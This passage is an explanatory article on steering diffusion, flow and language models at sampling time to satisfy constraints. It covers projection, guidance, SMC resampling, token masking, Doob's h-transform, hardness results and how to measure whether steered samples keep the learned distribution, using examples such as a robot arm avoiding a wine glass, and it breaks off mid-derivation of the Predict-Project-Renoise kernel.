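# Does Inference-Time Constraint Steering Preserve the Distribution a Generative Policy Learned?

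## What is a generative policy, and how can its samples be constrained without retraining?

A generative model is a neural network trained on examples to produce new ones of the same kind, such as pictures, paragraphs, simulated fluid flows, or motions of a robot arm. Its outputs are random, so two runs on the same input usually give different results, and training determines how probable each result is. The *base distribution*, p(x), is the distribution the trained model samples from without intervention. The model is a *generative policy* if a person or machine acts on its samples, as when a robot carries out a sampled motion or a customer acts on an assistant's advice.

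Users often want such a model's samples to satisfy a rule that wasn't part of its training. They can retrain the model, or they can *steer* it, which means changing how it generates samples without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). How the model draws a sample determines what steering can do.

### How the models draw a sample

Most language models are *autoregressive*. They build a text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token; the sampler draws one, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, write in the standard form:

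p(x₁, …, xₘ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

Each factor sums to one by itself, so anyone with access to the model can compute the exact probability of a finished text. Diffusion models usually allow only a bound or an approximation.

A *diffusion model* works on the whole sample at once and starts from noise. To train one, engineers take a real example x₀, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix the two:

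xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε

Here t = 0 is the clean example and t = 1 is pure noise. The network takes the mixture as input and learns to predict the noise in it. Many diffusion models mix in other proportions, but Lai and colleagues show that changing the time variable and rescaling converts one mixing schedule into another. Robotics papers often reverse the time convention, with noise at 0 and data at 1. Sampling starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step, the network computes a slightly cleaner version, and the sampler draws the next state at random from a narrow Gaussian centered on it. After enough steps, the noise is gone.

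The quantity that drives this process is the *score*:

s(x, t) = ∇ₓ log pₜ(x)

where pₜ is the distribution of all examples mixed with noise to level t. The score is an arrow, attached to every noisy state, that points towards states which are more common at that noise level. A network that predicts noise already supplies it, since the score is the predicted noise divided by −t.

A *flow model* makes the same journey without the random steps. Its network learns a *velocity field*, the average direction of travel at each point:

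v(x, t) = E[ε − x₀ | xₜ = x]

E is the average over every pair of example and noise that could have produced the state x. The velocity v(x, t) points from data to noise, so the sampler moves in the opposite direction, replacing x with x − v(x, t)/n at each of n steps. The starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same noise always produces the same output.

Diffusion and flow models are closely related. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) explain in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* that, under mild conditions, every diffusion has a deterministic flow with the same distribution at every moment, and that adding noise to a flow leaves its distributions unchanged if a term in the score corrects for it. The choice between them is largely a matter of convenience. Robotics has moved towards flows, which *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) attributes to faster sampling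 in fewer steps.

Steering methods lean heavily on one more quantity, the *clean-sample estimate*. It is the average of all the finished samples that a noisy state could have come from:

x̂₀(x, t) = E[x₀ | xₜ = x] = x − t · v(x, t)

A single run of the network produces this estimate at any point during sampling, so previewing an unfinished sample takes little compute. But the estimate is an average of possible clean samples and may not resemble any of them. Suppose a model's only clean samples are −1 and +1, equally likely. At t = 1 the state is pure noise and carries no information about which number is coming, so the estimate is 0, a value the model never produces. As t falls, the estimate drifts towards either −1 or +1.

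### From samples to actions

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots. The model denoises a short sequence of future commands, called an *action chunk*, instead of an image, and takes the robot's recent camera images as an additional input. The base distribution is therefore a distribution over chunks given what the robot currently observes. The model is trained on demonstrations by people, who do not all perform a task the same way. In one task, the robot must push a T-shaped block and can go around it on the left or the right. A model that produced one average motion would have trouble here. The diffusion policy learned both routes and kept to one of them in each attempt.

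The robot usually carries out only part of each chunk before it looks again and samples a new one. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) call the length of the chunk the prediction horizon and the number of commands carried out the execution horizon. A long execution horizon makes the robot slow to react to changes, while a short one gives it more chances to jerk from one route to another mid-task.

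Current robot policies follow the same scheme at a much larger scale. Most are *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output motor commands. The model in *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a frozen vision-language network of 552 billion parameters with a smaller network that turns noise into a chunk in four flow steps. On the simulated tabletop tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, each chunk holds 16 commands, and the robot executes eight of them before replanning. Some robot policies are autoregressive instead. They split the range of each movement into discrete tokens and predict these one after another. *ActionCache* (2026) sorts the whole field into these two types.

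### A glass in front of the drawer

*CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) gives an example of the problem steering is meant to solve. A robot arm has learned to open a drawer from demonstrations, none of which included a wine glass. When the arm is deployed, someone has left a wine glass beside the drawer, and the arm must not touch it.

Suppose the policy reaches for the handle in three ways. Of every 100 chunks it samples, 60 pass through the spot where the glass now stands, 30 go around it on the left, and 10 go around it on the right. These numbers are invented, but *Constraining Streaming Flow Models for Adapting Learned Robot Trajectory Distributions* (2026) reports that learned policies often collide with objects in unfamiliar surroundings because training encodes obstacle geometry only weakly.

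The owner could record new demonstrations with a glass in the scene and retrain, but next week the obstacle might be a vase, or the glass might be somewhere else. People steer mainly because they learn the constraint only at deployment, and no training set covers every kitchen. The same holds outside robotics. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diffusion Tree Sampling* that fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a finished image model, doesn't help when the objective is unknown until sampling. Even when the objective is known in advance, fine-tuning requires resource-intensive retraining every time the objective changes, as Oh, Kim and Lee (2026) note in *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment*. Steering instead adds computation during sampling, which can cause delay.

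The owner wants a motion that avoids the glass and that the policy might well have produced anyway. The second requirement matters because everything the arm has learned about drawers is in the policy. A chunk that avoids the glass by raising the gripper toward the ceiling satisfies the rule but leaves the drawer closed.

### Hard and soft constraints

"Do not touch the glass" is a *hard constraint*, meaning that a chunk either satisfies it or violates it. The chunks that satisfy it make up the *allowed set*, C. In *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*, Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026) write each constraint as an inequality on the positions the robot will pass through, so checking whether a chunk is in C requires predicting where its commands will take the arm.

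A *soft constraint* is a score to raise or a penalty to lower. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of keeping the gripper nearly vertical while it carries a full cup, where some tilt is tolerable but less is better. In text, "the answer must be valid JSON" (a rigid data format) is a hard constraint, while "the answer should be polite" is a soft one. Requiring a picture to match its caption as closely as possible is also a soft constraint, and the *reward* is a computed measure of the match.

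A hard constraint is stricter than a soft one, and it also gives no direction for correcting a sample, because it is only satisfied or violated. Methods that need a direction have to replace the rule with a smooth cost, such as a penalty that grows as the arm nears the glass. This turns the hard constraint into a soft one, since the cost discourages contact without ruling it out.

### What each method would do with the glass

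The simplest methods leave the sampling process unchanged. *Rejection sampling* draws complete chunks from the policy until one is in the allowed set, which takes two and a half draws on average with the numbers above. *Best-of-n* draws a fixed number n of samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. Rejection sampling works well when 40 chunks in 100 avoid the glass, but if only one in 100,000 did, the arm would stand still for a long time waiting for an allowed chunk. The other methods exist mostly to handle cases where allowed chunks are that rare.

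*Projection* repairs a finished sample by replacing the chunk x with the nearest member of the allowed set C, the x′ in C that minimizes the distance ‖x′ − x‖. For example, if the chunk is a list of gripper positions and the policy has sampled a straight reach, a few of those positions may lie inside the glass. Projection moves each of them to the closest point just outside and leaves the rest unchanged, which puts a kink in the reach where it skims the glass. For simple shapes, a formula gives the nearest point; for others, a short numerical search finds it. The projected chunk is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint, provided that the robot has the position of the glass right. However, the calculation doesn't use the policy, so it can return a kinked reach that the policy may never produce. Some versions project after every denoising step instead of once at the end, so that later steps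 may smooth out the kink.

*Gradient guidance* intervenes while the sample is still forming. Its justification is Bayes' rule, which in terms of scores reads

∇ₓ log pₜ(x | c) = ∇ₓ log pₜ(x) + ∇ₓ log pₜ(c | x)

with c standing for "the constraint holds". The first term on the right is the score that the model already has. The second is an extra push towards states likely to end well, and, as Lai and colleagues explain, it is generally out of reach, because computing it means averaging over all the ways in which the noisy state might be completed. Practical methods put the gradient of a cost in its place. In the generic form that Chen and colleagues give, the sampler takes its ordinary denoising step and then subtracts w times the gradient of the cost, where w sets the strength of the push. For the arm, the sampler would typically compute the clean-sample estimate at each step, measure how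 close that path comes to the glass, work out which change to the noisy chunk would move the path away, and nudge the chunk accordingly. With a small w the arm may still hit the glass, and with a large one the nudges may carry the chunk away from anything in the demonstrations. There is a further worry early on, when the estimate can be a blend of left-hand and right-hand reaches: the nudge then responds to a path that no finished chunk would follow.

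*SMC (sequential Monte Carlo) resampling* denoises many candidates, called *particles*, in parallel. With eight particles, for example, each starts from different noise. After a denoising step, the sampler previews each particle through its clean-sample estimate and weights it by how well the preview satisfies the constraint. It then draws eight new particles from the old eight, with replacement and in proportion to weight. If five of the previews run into the glass, those five particles will mostly vanish, and copies of the other three will replace them. Oh and colleagues describe the same loop of propagating, weighting and resampling for image models. The method resembles rejection, except that it discards poor candidates before they are fully denoised. It needs randomness between steps because two copies of a particle in a deterministic flow would stay identical to the end, so Oh and colleagues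 replace a flow with its random counterpart before they resample.

Guidance and SMC resampling need a process with intermediate states, which some of the newest robot policies lack because they turn noise into a chunk of actions in a single run of the network. Chen and colleagues steer these policies by adjusting the input noise until the resulting chunk satisfies the constraints. They penalize noise of a size that the policy would seldom receive. In principle, the idea also applies to slower models, since one can treat any diffusion or flow policy as a map from a random input and the robot's state to an action, as *Steering Generative Reinforcement Learning into Stable Robotic Controller* (2026) does.

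### Constraints on text

Text can't be adjusted by small amounts, and it has no obvious "nearest allowed sentence." The usual method for hard constraints on language models, *token masking*, instead changes the model's list of token probabilities at each step. Before each draw, a checking program marks the tokens that would break the rule. The sampler sets their probabilities to zero and divides the remaining ones by their sum.

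Suppose the output must be a JSON object or array, so it has to open with a curly or square bracket. The model gives the word "Sure" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, a curly bracket 0.3 and a square bracket 0.2. Masking removes "Sure" and rescales the probabilities of the curly and square brackets to 0.6 and 0.4. The sampler draws one of the two, and the checker moves on to the second position, where a different set of tokens is legal. The same procedure would work for a robot policy that predicts its movements as tokens. The finished output obeys the rule as long as the checker only allows tokens from which a legal ending can still be reached.

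## What would it mean to constrain a model and keep what it learned?

Enforcing a rule that forbids something the model sometimes does will change the distribution of its samples, whatever the steering method. So "keeping what the model learned" can only mean changing that distribution as little as the rule permits. This is a definite standard once we specify how to measure the change.

### The smallest change that obeys a rule

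Take a model with four possible outputs, which it produces with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and a rule that forbids the first. The obvious repair is to delete the forbidden output and scale up the others. These add up to 0.5, so each of them doubles, to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The result is the *conditional distribution*:

p(x | C) = p(x) / p(C) for x in C, and 0 elsewhere

The probability that an unsteered sample lands in the allowed set, p(C), is 0.5 in this case. For the robot arm and the wine glass, p(C) was 0.4, and under the conditional distribution the arm goes left in 75 of 100 attempts and right in 25.

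A different sampler might return the second, third and fourth outputs, the three that are allowed, with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0. It never breaks the rule, and it returns only outputs the base model could produce. But it returns the second output nine times as often as the third, while the base model returns it only twice as often, and it never returns the fourth, which the base model sometimes does.

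These ratios contain much of what a model has learned. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that is 100 times as likely to generate a sentence saying potatoes were first cultivated in South America as one saying they were first cultivated in Africa. If both sentences satisfy the constraint, the conditional distribution keeps the factor of 100. A sampler that draws from a different distribution can change this ratio, even when the constraint has nothing to do with where potatoes were first cultivated.

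The usual measure of how far a distribution q has moved from p is the *KL divergence*:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the value is zero only if q and p are identical. For the conditional distribution the ratio inside the logarithm is 1/p(C) at every allowed x, so the divergence from the base is simply −log p(C), or 0.69 nats in the example. No distribution that obeys the rule gets closer. As Kim and colleagues prove, every q that stays inside C satisfies

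KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p(· | C)) − log p(C)

The term −log p(C) is the divergence that the constraint itself requires, so it is the same for every method. The other term measures the distortion that the method adds, and it is zero only for the conditional distribution. The lopsided sampler's total is 0.95 nats, of which it adds 0.26. This added distortion looks small because KL divergence depends on the direction in which it is taken. In the other direction, KL(p(· | C) ‖ q) is infinite, since q never produces an output that should appear one time in ten.

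The formula fails for constraints that hold only on an infinitely thin set. For example, a sample from a continuous model satisfies an exact conservation law with probability zero, so −log p(C) is infinite. In practice, researchers accept samples within a small tolerance and treat the exact constraint as the limit as that tolerance goes to zero.

### When the constraint is a score

For a soft constraint, the counterpart is the *tilted distribution*:

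p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z

where r is the reward and Z, the average of exp(λ r(x)) under the base model, makes the probabilities sum to one. Two outputs with equal reward keep their old ratio, and each extra unit of reward multiplies an output's odds by e^λ.

The exponential may look arbitrary, but it follows from asking for high reward and a small change at once. Substituting the definition of p_λ into the KL divergence gives

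E_q[r(x)] − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p) = (1/λ) log Z − (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p_λ)

The left side is the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the base distribution. On the right, only the last term depends on q, and it is zero exactly when q is the tilted distribution. Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty optimize the same quantity, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) makes explicit. Training and steering therefore have the same target distribution in that setting.

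A hard constraint is the extreme case of tilting. If the allowed outputs in the example have a reward of 1 and the forbidden one has a reward of 0, the forbidden output still turns up 12% of the time with λ = 2 and 0.7% with λ = 5. As λ grows without limit, the tilted distribution becomes the conditional one.

All this depends on measuring change by KL divergence, which is not the only option. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) compares it with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples must move to turn one distribution into the other. In their example, the base distribution has two equal humps, centered at −2 and +2, and the reward falls with distance from +2. The best response under KL divergence is to reweight the base distribution, which leaves about 11% of the samples in the left hump. The best response under the Wasserstein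 distance is to move every sample halfway towards +2, which puts the left hump around 0, where the base density is about a thirtieth of its peak.

For a hard constraint, projection moves each sample to the nearest allowed point. This minimizes the Wasserstein distance from the original distribution, but that distance doesn't measure whether the new point resembles anything the model learned. KL divergence is a better measure of whether the learned distribution is preserved, because it becomes infinite as soon as a sampler puts probability where the base distribution has none.

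### Reaching the target one step at a time

The conditional and tilted distributions describe finished samples, while a sampler has to choose a token or a denoising step before it knows how the sample will end. The *completion probability*, h, bridges the gap. For a partly written text, h is the probability that the text ends up in the allowed set if the base model writes the rest. Bayes' rule then gives the correct distribution for the next token:

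p(next token | text so far, C) = p(next token | text so far) × h(after) / h(before)

where "before" is the text so far and "after" is the same text with the new token. Multiply these factors along a whole text and the values of h cancel in pairs, leaving p(x) × h(finished text) / h(empty text). For a finished text h is 1 or 0, depending on whether it obeys the rule, and for an empty text h is p(C). The product is exactly the conditional distribution. Mathematicians call this construction *Doob's h-transform*, after Joseph Doob, who studied conditioned random motion in the 1950s.

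Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, work through a small case in which the only legal texts are "a" and "ba". The model opens with "a" with probability 0.6 and with "b" with probability 0.4. It correctly stops after "a" with probability 0.1 and continues correctly after "b" with probability 0.01. These are the values of h after each opening, so h at the start is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.064. The h-transform raises the probability of "a" to 0.94 and cuts that of "b" to 0.06. A sampler that checked only for legality would leave them at 0.6 and 0.4, because both are legal openings.

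If a reward replaces the rule, h becomes the expected value of exp(λ r(x)) over the base model's completions, and the same formula gives the tilted distribution.

For a diffusion model, imagine training on allowed samples only. At noise level t, the noisy states would have the density

pₜ(x | C) = pₜ(x) × h(x, t) / p(C)

where h(x, t) is the probability that the clean sample behind the noisy state x is in C. Take logarithms and then gradients, and the constant p(C) drops out. The correct score is the base score plus ∇ₓ log h(x, t), which is the extra push in the Bayes' rule equation behind gradient guidance. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe (2026), in *Predict-Project-Renoise*, derive it in this way. A sampler that adds this gradient at every step draws from the conditional distribution, apart from errors in the network and the step size. In a flow model, the equivalent correction is to subtract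 t/(1 − t) times the same gradient from the velocity. For a reward, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, define h(x, t) as the average of exp(λ r(x₀)) over the clean samples x₀ that could lie behind x.

The model whose only clean samples are −1 and +1 is simple enough to work this out by hand. Suppose the rule is that the sample must be positive. Then

h(x, t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(1 − t)x / t²))

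At t = 1, pure noise, h is one half everywhere and its gradient is zero, so the sampler starts from the same noise as before. At t = 0.5, the correction is stronger where the base model would probably break the rule than where it would probably comply. A state at −0.5 has a completion probability of 0.12 and receives a push of 3.5 towards the positive side, while a state at +0.5 has a completion probability of 0.88 and receives a push of only 0.5.

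Practical steering methods differ mainly in what they substitute for h. Token masking rounds h up to 1 for every token that has some legal ending and sets it to 0 for all others. Gradient guidance usually scores a single estimate of the clean sample, when it should average over all the clean samples that are still possible. Some versions average over only a handful of sampled completions, which biases the gradient. SMC resampling uses similar estimates to weight its particles. Projection uses only the nearest allowed completion. Rejection sampling and best-of-n evaluate finished samples, so they don't need to estimate h.

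### The price of exactness

One can estimate h by having the base model finish the sample many times and taking the fraction of completions that are allowed, but a text sampler would have to do this for every plausible next token at every position. The estimate is also unreliable when h is small. If h is 0.001, a hundred completions will include no allowed sample about nine times in ten, and the estimate will then be zero.

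There are exceptions where h can be computed exactly. Kim and colleagues point out that this is possible for rules like "contains this word" if the text model has a finite number of internal states, such as a model that looks only at the last few words. Neural language models have no such finite set of states to work through. They do handle one constraint exactly: if the text must begin with a given passage, the model can simply continue from it.

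Rejection sampling does not use h. It draws from p until a sample satisfies the constraint. Each draw has probability p(x) of being a particular allowed x, and a failure only restarts the procedure, so the accepted sample follows the conditional distribution p(x)/p(C). The method also works for rewards if one knows the highest possible reward, r_max, and accepts each draw with probability exp(λ(r(x) − r_max)).

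For a hard constraint, the method needs 1/p(C) draws on average. This equals the exponential of the KL divergence, −log p(C), so each additional nat of divergence multiplies the average number of draws by about 2.7. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves a more general relation of this kind for importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution by weighting samples from another. In a fairly general setting, an accurate estimate needs about exp(KL) samples.

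Rejection sampling can take many attempts even when the constraint is modest. Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B, a small language model, write 30-token passages that had to include the word "amazing", and about one in 435 did. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the database engine SQLite, and only 2 of 500 fitted the required grammar. A deployed system can rarely make hundreds of attempts per answer, but researchers often can, so they use rejection samples as the ground truth for evaluating faster methods.

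### What the hardness proofs rule out

A cleverer algorithm might conceivably get exact samples for much less. In general it can't, under standard assumptions of cryptography and complexity theory.

*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) studies a common form of conditioning, in which one samples the images that could have produced a given noisy, partial measurement. The proof uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute and hard to invert. In simplified form, each sample from the distribution is a random string s followed by f(s), where f is a one-way function. Drawing a pair is easy because one can pick s and then compute f(s). But if the second half is fixed, the sampler has to invert f to find a matching first half. Most of the technical work goes into encoding the pair so that a network of reasonable size can represent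 the scores, which shows that the difficulty lies in the conditioning and not in the model.

If one-way functions exist, every algorithm takes more than polynomial time on some problems of this kind. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, as many cryptographers suspect, rejection sampling is close to the best possible general method, and SMC resampling needs exponentially many particles. *Posterior Sampling with Denoising Oracles via Tilted Transport* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using the Ising model, a model of interacting magnetic spins that is hard to sample.

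Sampling from a tilted distribution can be hard even when the reward is simple. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) gives an example in which the base distribution is d fair coins, each worth −1 or +1. The coins split a list of d whole numbers into two groups, one coin per number. The reward is −(d + 5) times the squared difference between the groups' totals. If an even split exists, the tilted distribution puts at least 200/201 of its probability on even splits, so a good sampler would almost certainly find one. But deciding whether an even split exists is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for it.

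In the same paper, Moitra and colleagues show that other rewards are easy. For a linear reward, the tilted score can be computed exactly by evaluating the same network at a shifted point and adding a constant. Rewards that grow with the square of the distance along a few directions are tractable too. Rewards that penalize distance from a target value are hard, and practical constraints such as "match this measurement" and "stay near this line" have that form. The hardness proof needs enormous coefficients in the reward, so it doesn't rule out an algorithm whose running time grows with them. Moitra and colleagues' comparison of the two distances shows that these same penalties become easy to handle under the Wasserstein distance. Projection is probably appealing partly because it solves this easier problem.

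Generating text under a constraint can be hard too. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that producing even one valid string can be NP-hard when checking a string is quick. A checker that can tell whether an unfinished string still has a valid ending removes this difficulty. In their simplest example, it cuts the expected number of model calls from 2ᴰ × D to 2D for strings of length D. But such a checker shows only whether h is above zero, and Botta and colleagues prove that accepting tokens using only this information can still produce valid strings in the wrong proportions.

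Training doesn't solve this problem in general either. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, there are efficient language models and efficiently checkable rules for which no efficient autoregressive model, however it is obtained, can reproduce the conditional distribution.

These are worst cases, built by hiding a puzzle inside the distribution, and there is no evidence that tasks involving drawers and wine glasses contain one. The theorems rule out a fast method with a guarantee for every model and constraint, but fast methods could still come close on the models people use. Whether a given method does can only be determined by measuring it.

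### Three ways to miss, and how to detect them

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe distinguish three failures. The steered arm may still hit the glass, which breaks the constraint. It may avoid the glass with a jerk that the policy would never have produced, which makes the motion off-distribution. Or each motion may be safe and natural but the proportions wrong, as when the arm always passes on the left even though the policy also learned to pass on the right.

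Broken constraints are the easiest failure to count. The *feasibility rate* is the share of samples that satisfy the constraint. If the constraint is an equation, a sample only has to satisfy it within a tolerance.

Off-distribution samples are harder to detect. Diffusion models rarely give exact probabilities, so researchers look for artifacts instead. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe trained a diffusion model on solutions of the chaotic Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation. These solutions are continuous, so a sudden jump in a steered sample shows that it is off-distribution.

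A single sample can't reveal wrong proportions, so detecting them requires comparing a set of steered samples with a set of rejection samples. The *nearest-neighbor two-sample test* pools the two sets, links every sample to its nearest neighbors, and counts the links that join a steered sample to a rejection sample. About half the links do so if the sets have the same size and the same distribution. The count is low when steered samples cluster in regions with few rejection samples.

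Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe ran this test on 24 two-dimensional problems. Their method satisfied the constraint in 79.0% of samples and a rival method, HDC, in 30.3%, but both had a cross-link rate of 0.375, short of 0.5. Their method therefore satisfied the constraint far more often, but its samples matched the reference set no better or worse than HDC's by this measure.

Rejection sampling is usually infeasible in high dimensions, so researchers measure *ensemble spread* instead. They draw many samples under the same constraint, 32 in the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky and weather experiments, and measure how much the samples differ from one another. They also measure the error of the ensemble's average against the true outcome. If the sampler is faithful, the spread and the error should be equal after a small correction for ensemble size. Too little spread for the error means that the sampler has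 collapsed onto a few answers and is overconfident. Equality doesn't prove that the sampler is faithful, because very different distributions can have the same spread.

A success rate does not show whether samples follow the model's conditional distribution. Kim and colleagues added a request for the word "amazing" to the prompt and rejected any passage that lacked it. Every remaining passage met the constraint, and the request greatly reduced the number of attempts needed. But the word clustered near the beginning, whereas in true conditional samples it appeared fairly evenly throughout. The passages also resembled one another more, with an overlap in five-word sequences of 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.032 for the conditional distribution.

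Whether the proportions matter depends on the use. Botta and colleagues observe that they don't matter to someone who wants a proof or a working program, because that person needs only one good sample. A weather forecaster who estimates the chance of a storm from an ensemble needs the proportions to be right. So do software testers, who generate many inputs hoping that some will crash the program. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that test scripts from a sampler whose output was always valid but had the wrong proportions reached less of SQLite's code than scripts from a sampler closer to the conditional distribution.

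## Does projecting samples onto the allowed set keep the learned distribution?

Suppose a model's samples are single numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each sample must be at least 1. Without steering, 16% of samples meet this rule. Projection moves the remaining 84% to the nearest allowed number, which is exactly 1, and the projected samples have a mean of 1.08. The conditional distribution is the part of the bell curve above 1, scaled up. It has a mean of 1.53 and no cluster of samples at exactly 1. About 14% of its samples exceed 2, compared with 2% of the projected ones.

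Measured by KL divergence, this error is infinite because the base model assigns zero probability to the exact value 1. Each projected sample still looks plausible on its own, since numbers around 1 are common under the base model. In higher dimensions, individual samples can also look wrong, because the nearest allowed point may be far from anything the model generates, as with the kinked reach around the wine glass.

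Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, found this second kind of damage in microscope-style pictures of materials. Each picture had to have a prescribed porosity, meaning a fixed number of pixels darker than a threshold. Projection changes the pixels closest to the threshold until the count is right. When the researchers projected each picture only once, after it was finished, the quality dropped visibly. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, also got worse.

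### Projecting after every step

Their alternative, Projected Diffusion Models (PDM), projects the noisy state throughout sampling:

x ← P_C( x + γ s(x, t) + √(2γ) ε )

Here P_C returns the nearest allowed point, s is the score, γ is a small step size and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. Without P_C, the update is a *Langevin step*, which moves towards more probable states and then adds noise. Many such steps at a fixed noise level produce samples from the model's distribution at that level. PDM takes 100 steps at each of ten noise levels.

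Projection does less harm here because a sample can leave the edge again. In the normal example, a sample that lands on 1 receives fresh noise at the next step, which moves it back above 1 about half the time. After enough Langevin steps on the clean distribution, about 14% of samples sit exactly at 1 with a step size of 0.01, and about 1.5% with a step size of 0.0001. As the step size shrinks toward zero, so does the share of samples at 1, and the distribution of the samples approaches the conditional distribution.

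This good behavior depends on two conditions, which Blanke, Shamekh and colleagues (2025) set out in *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling*. The allowed set must be *convex*, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and the base distribution must be *log-concave*, which in practice means it has a single hump. The wine glass example breaks the first condition because a path to the left of the glass and a path to the right are both allowed, but their average goes through the glass.

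Christopher and colleagues prove a different guarantee for PDM: if the allowed set is convex, the output satisfies the constraint, whatever the base distribution. Their theory treats sampling as a search for the most probable allowed point, which the samples approach as the noise vanishes. In the normal example, that point is 1, so a sampler that carried out this search perfectly would return 1 every time, preserving even less of the learned distribution than a single projection at the end.

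Projecting noisy states causes another problem, because a noisy version of an allowed sample can fall outside the allowed set. In the normal example at t = 0.5, two thirds of the noisy states that belong to the conditional distribution lie below 1, and projecting after every step excludes them all. Christopher and colleagues concede that projecting noisy samples pulls the sampler away from the learned distribution. Later steps can repair this if the distribution has one hump, since the influence of the starting point gradually fades over Langevin steps, but if it has several, an early push towards the wrong hump can be permanent.

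Blanke and colleagues built a test in which this happens. Their base distribution produces fields on a 100 × 100 grid, and the strength of one wave in the field follows a distribution with two humps, a narrow one at positive values and a wide one at negative values. The constraint fixes the field's energy at a high level that only values from the negative hump can produce, so the wave should be negative in every correct sample. In 1,000 runs with projection after every step, every field had the right energy, but many had a positive wave. Fields with a given energy form a sphere, and projecting a field to the nearest point on that sphere multiplies it by a positive constant, which can make a positive wave taller but can't make it negative.

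Their remedy, CASAL, keeps two copies of each sample. The first takes Langevin steps and can leave the allowed set, while a spring-like force pulls it towards the second. The second follows the first, but projection keeps it in the allowed set. CASAL also keeps a running total of the gap between the copies and uses it to correct any gap that persists. In the energy test, CASAL's samples closely matched a reference set from rejection sampling. Blanke and colleagues prove that both copies approach the conditional distribution as the spring becomes infinitely stiff. Real runs use a finite stiffness, and the proof of how fast the copies converge again assumes a convex allowed set and a distribution with a single peak.

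### Projecting the clean-sample estimate

Constraints describe finished samples, so it seems more sensible to apply them to the clean-sample estimate than to a noisy state. Methods that do this compute the estimate, project it onto the allowed set, and add noise to continue sampling. Noisy states no longer have to lie in that set.

Projection can introduce jumps into a sample because the nearest allowed point differs from the estimate only where the constraint applies. In one of Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe's tests on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, the constraint fixes the sine of the solution at three of 128 moments. Direct projection changes the solution at those three moments but not at the neighboring ones, so the field jumps. If the projection comes late in sampling, few denoising steps remain to smooth out the jump.

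Projecting clean samples can still work much better than projecting noisy states. *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* (Christopher, Seamann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on RFDiffusion, a diffusion model that designs protein backbones. In one task, the protein had to fit inside a box and leave a cone-shaped space empty, as a pocket for another molecule would require. With PDM, which two of the researchers had also developed, all the structures met both constraints, but none was realistic. Atoms had piled up on the walls of the box and the surface of the cone, much as the numbers piled up at 1. When the researchers added the correct bond lengths and angles to the constraint, the projection never converged.

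Their new sampler, which projects the clean-sample estimate and then adds noise, produced structures that all satisfied the constraint, and 97.8% of them were realistic. Besides changing where projection happens, the sampler also moved helices and sheets as rigid pieces, shifted the protein's center and used SMC resampling, so part of the improvement may come from these additions.

A second, harder task required the protein to form hydrogen bonds of set lengths and angles with a target peptide (a short protein chain). The sampler met this constraint every time, but only 21.0% of its structures were realistic, compared with 32.0% from the unsteered model. A protein designer would still accept this loss, because the unsteered model never met the constraint in 31,000 attempts.

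The sampler solves for the nearest allowed structure in rounds, and in an ablation on one target, adding rounds made the structures less realistic. With one round per denoising step, 80% of structures were realistic; with two rounds, 70% were, and with three, 41%. All the structures satisfied the constraint in every case, so the extra rounds only moved the samples further from what the model had learned. Christopher and colleagues also counted how many usable proteins differed clearly from one another, but they did not test whether different kinds of protein appeared in the right proportions.

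### Projecting through the network

Predict-Project-Renoise (PPR), the method of Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, starts from a procedure that would be exact if anyone could carry it out. Given a noisy state x at noise level t, the procedure has two steps:

1. Draw a clean sample x₀ from those that could lie behind x and that satisfy the constraint.
2. Add fresh noise to x₀ to return to level t.

Together, the steps define a *kernel*, a rule for moving at random from one state to the next:

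Kₜ(x′ | x) = ∫_C p(x′ | x₀) p(x₀ | x, C) dx₀

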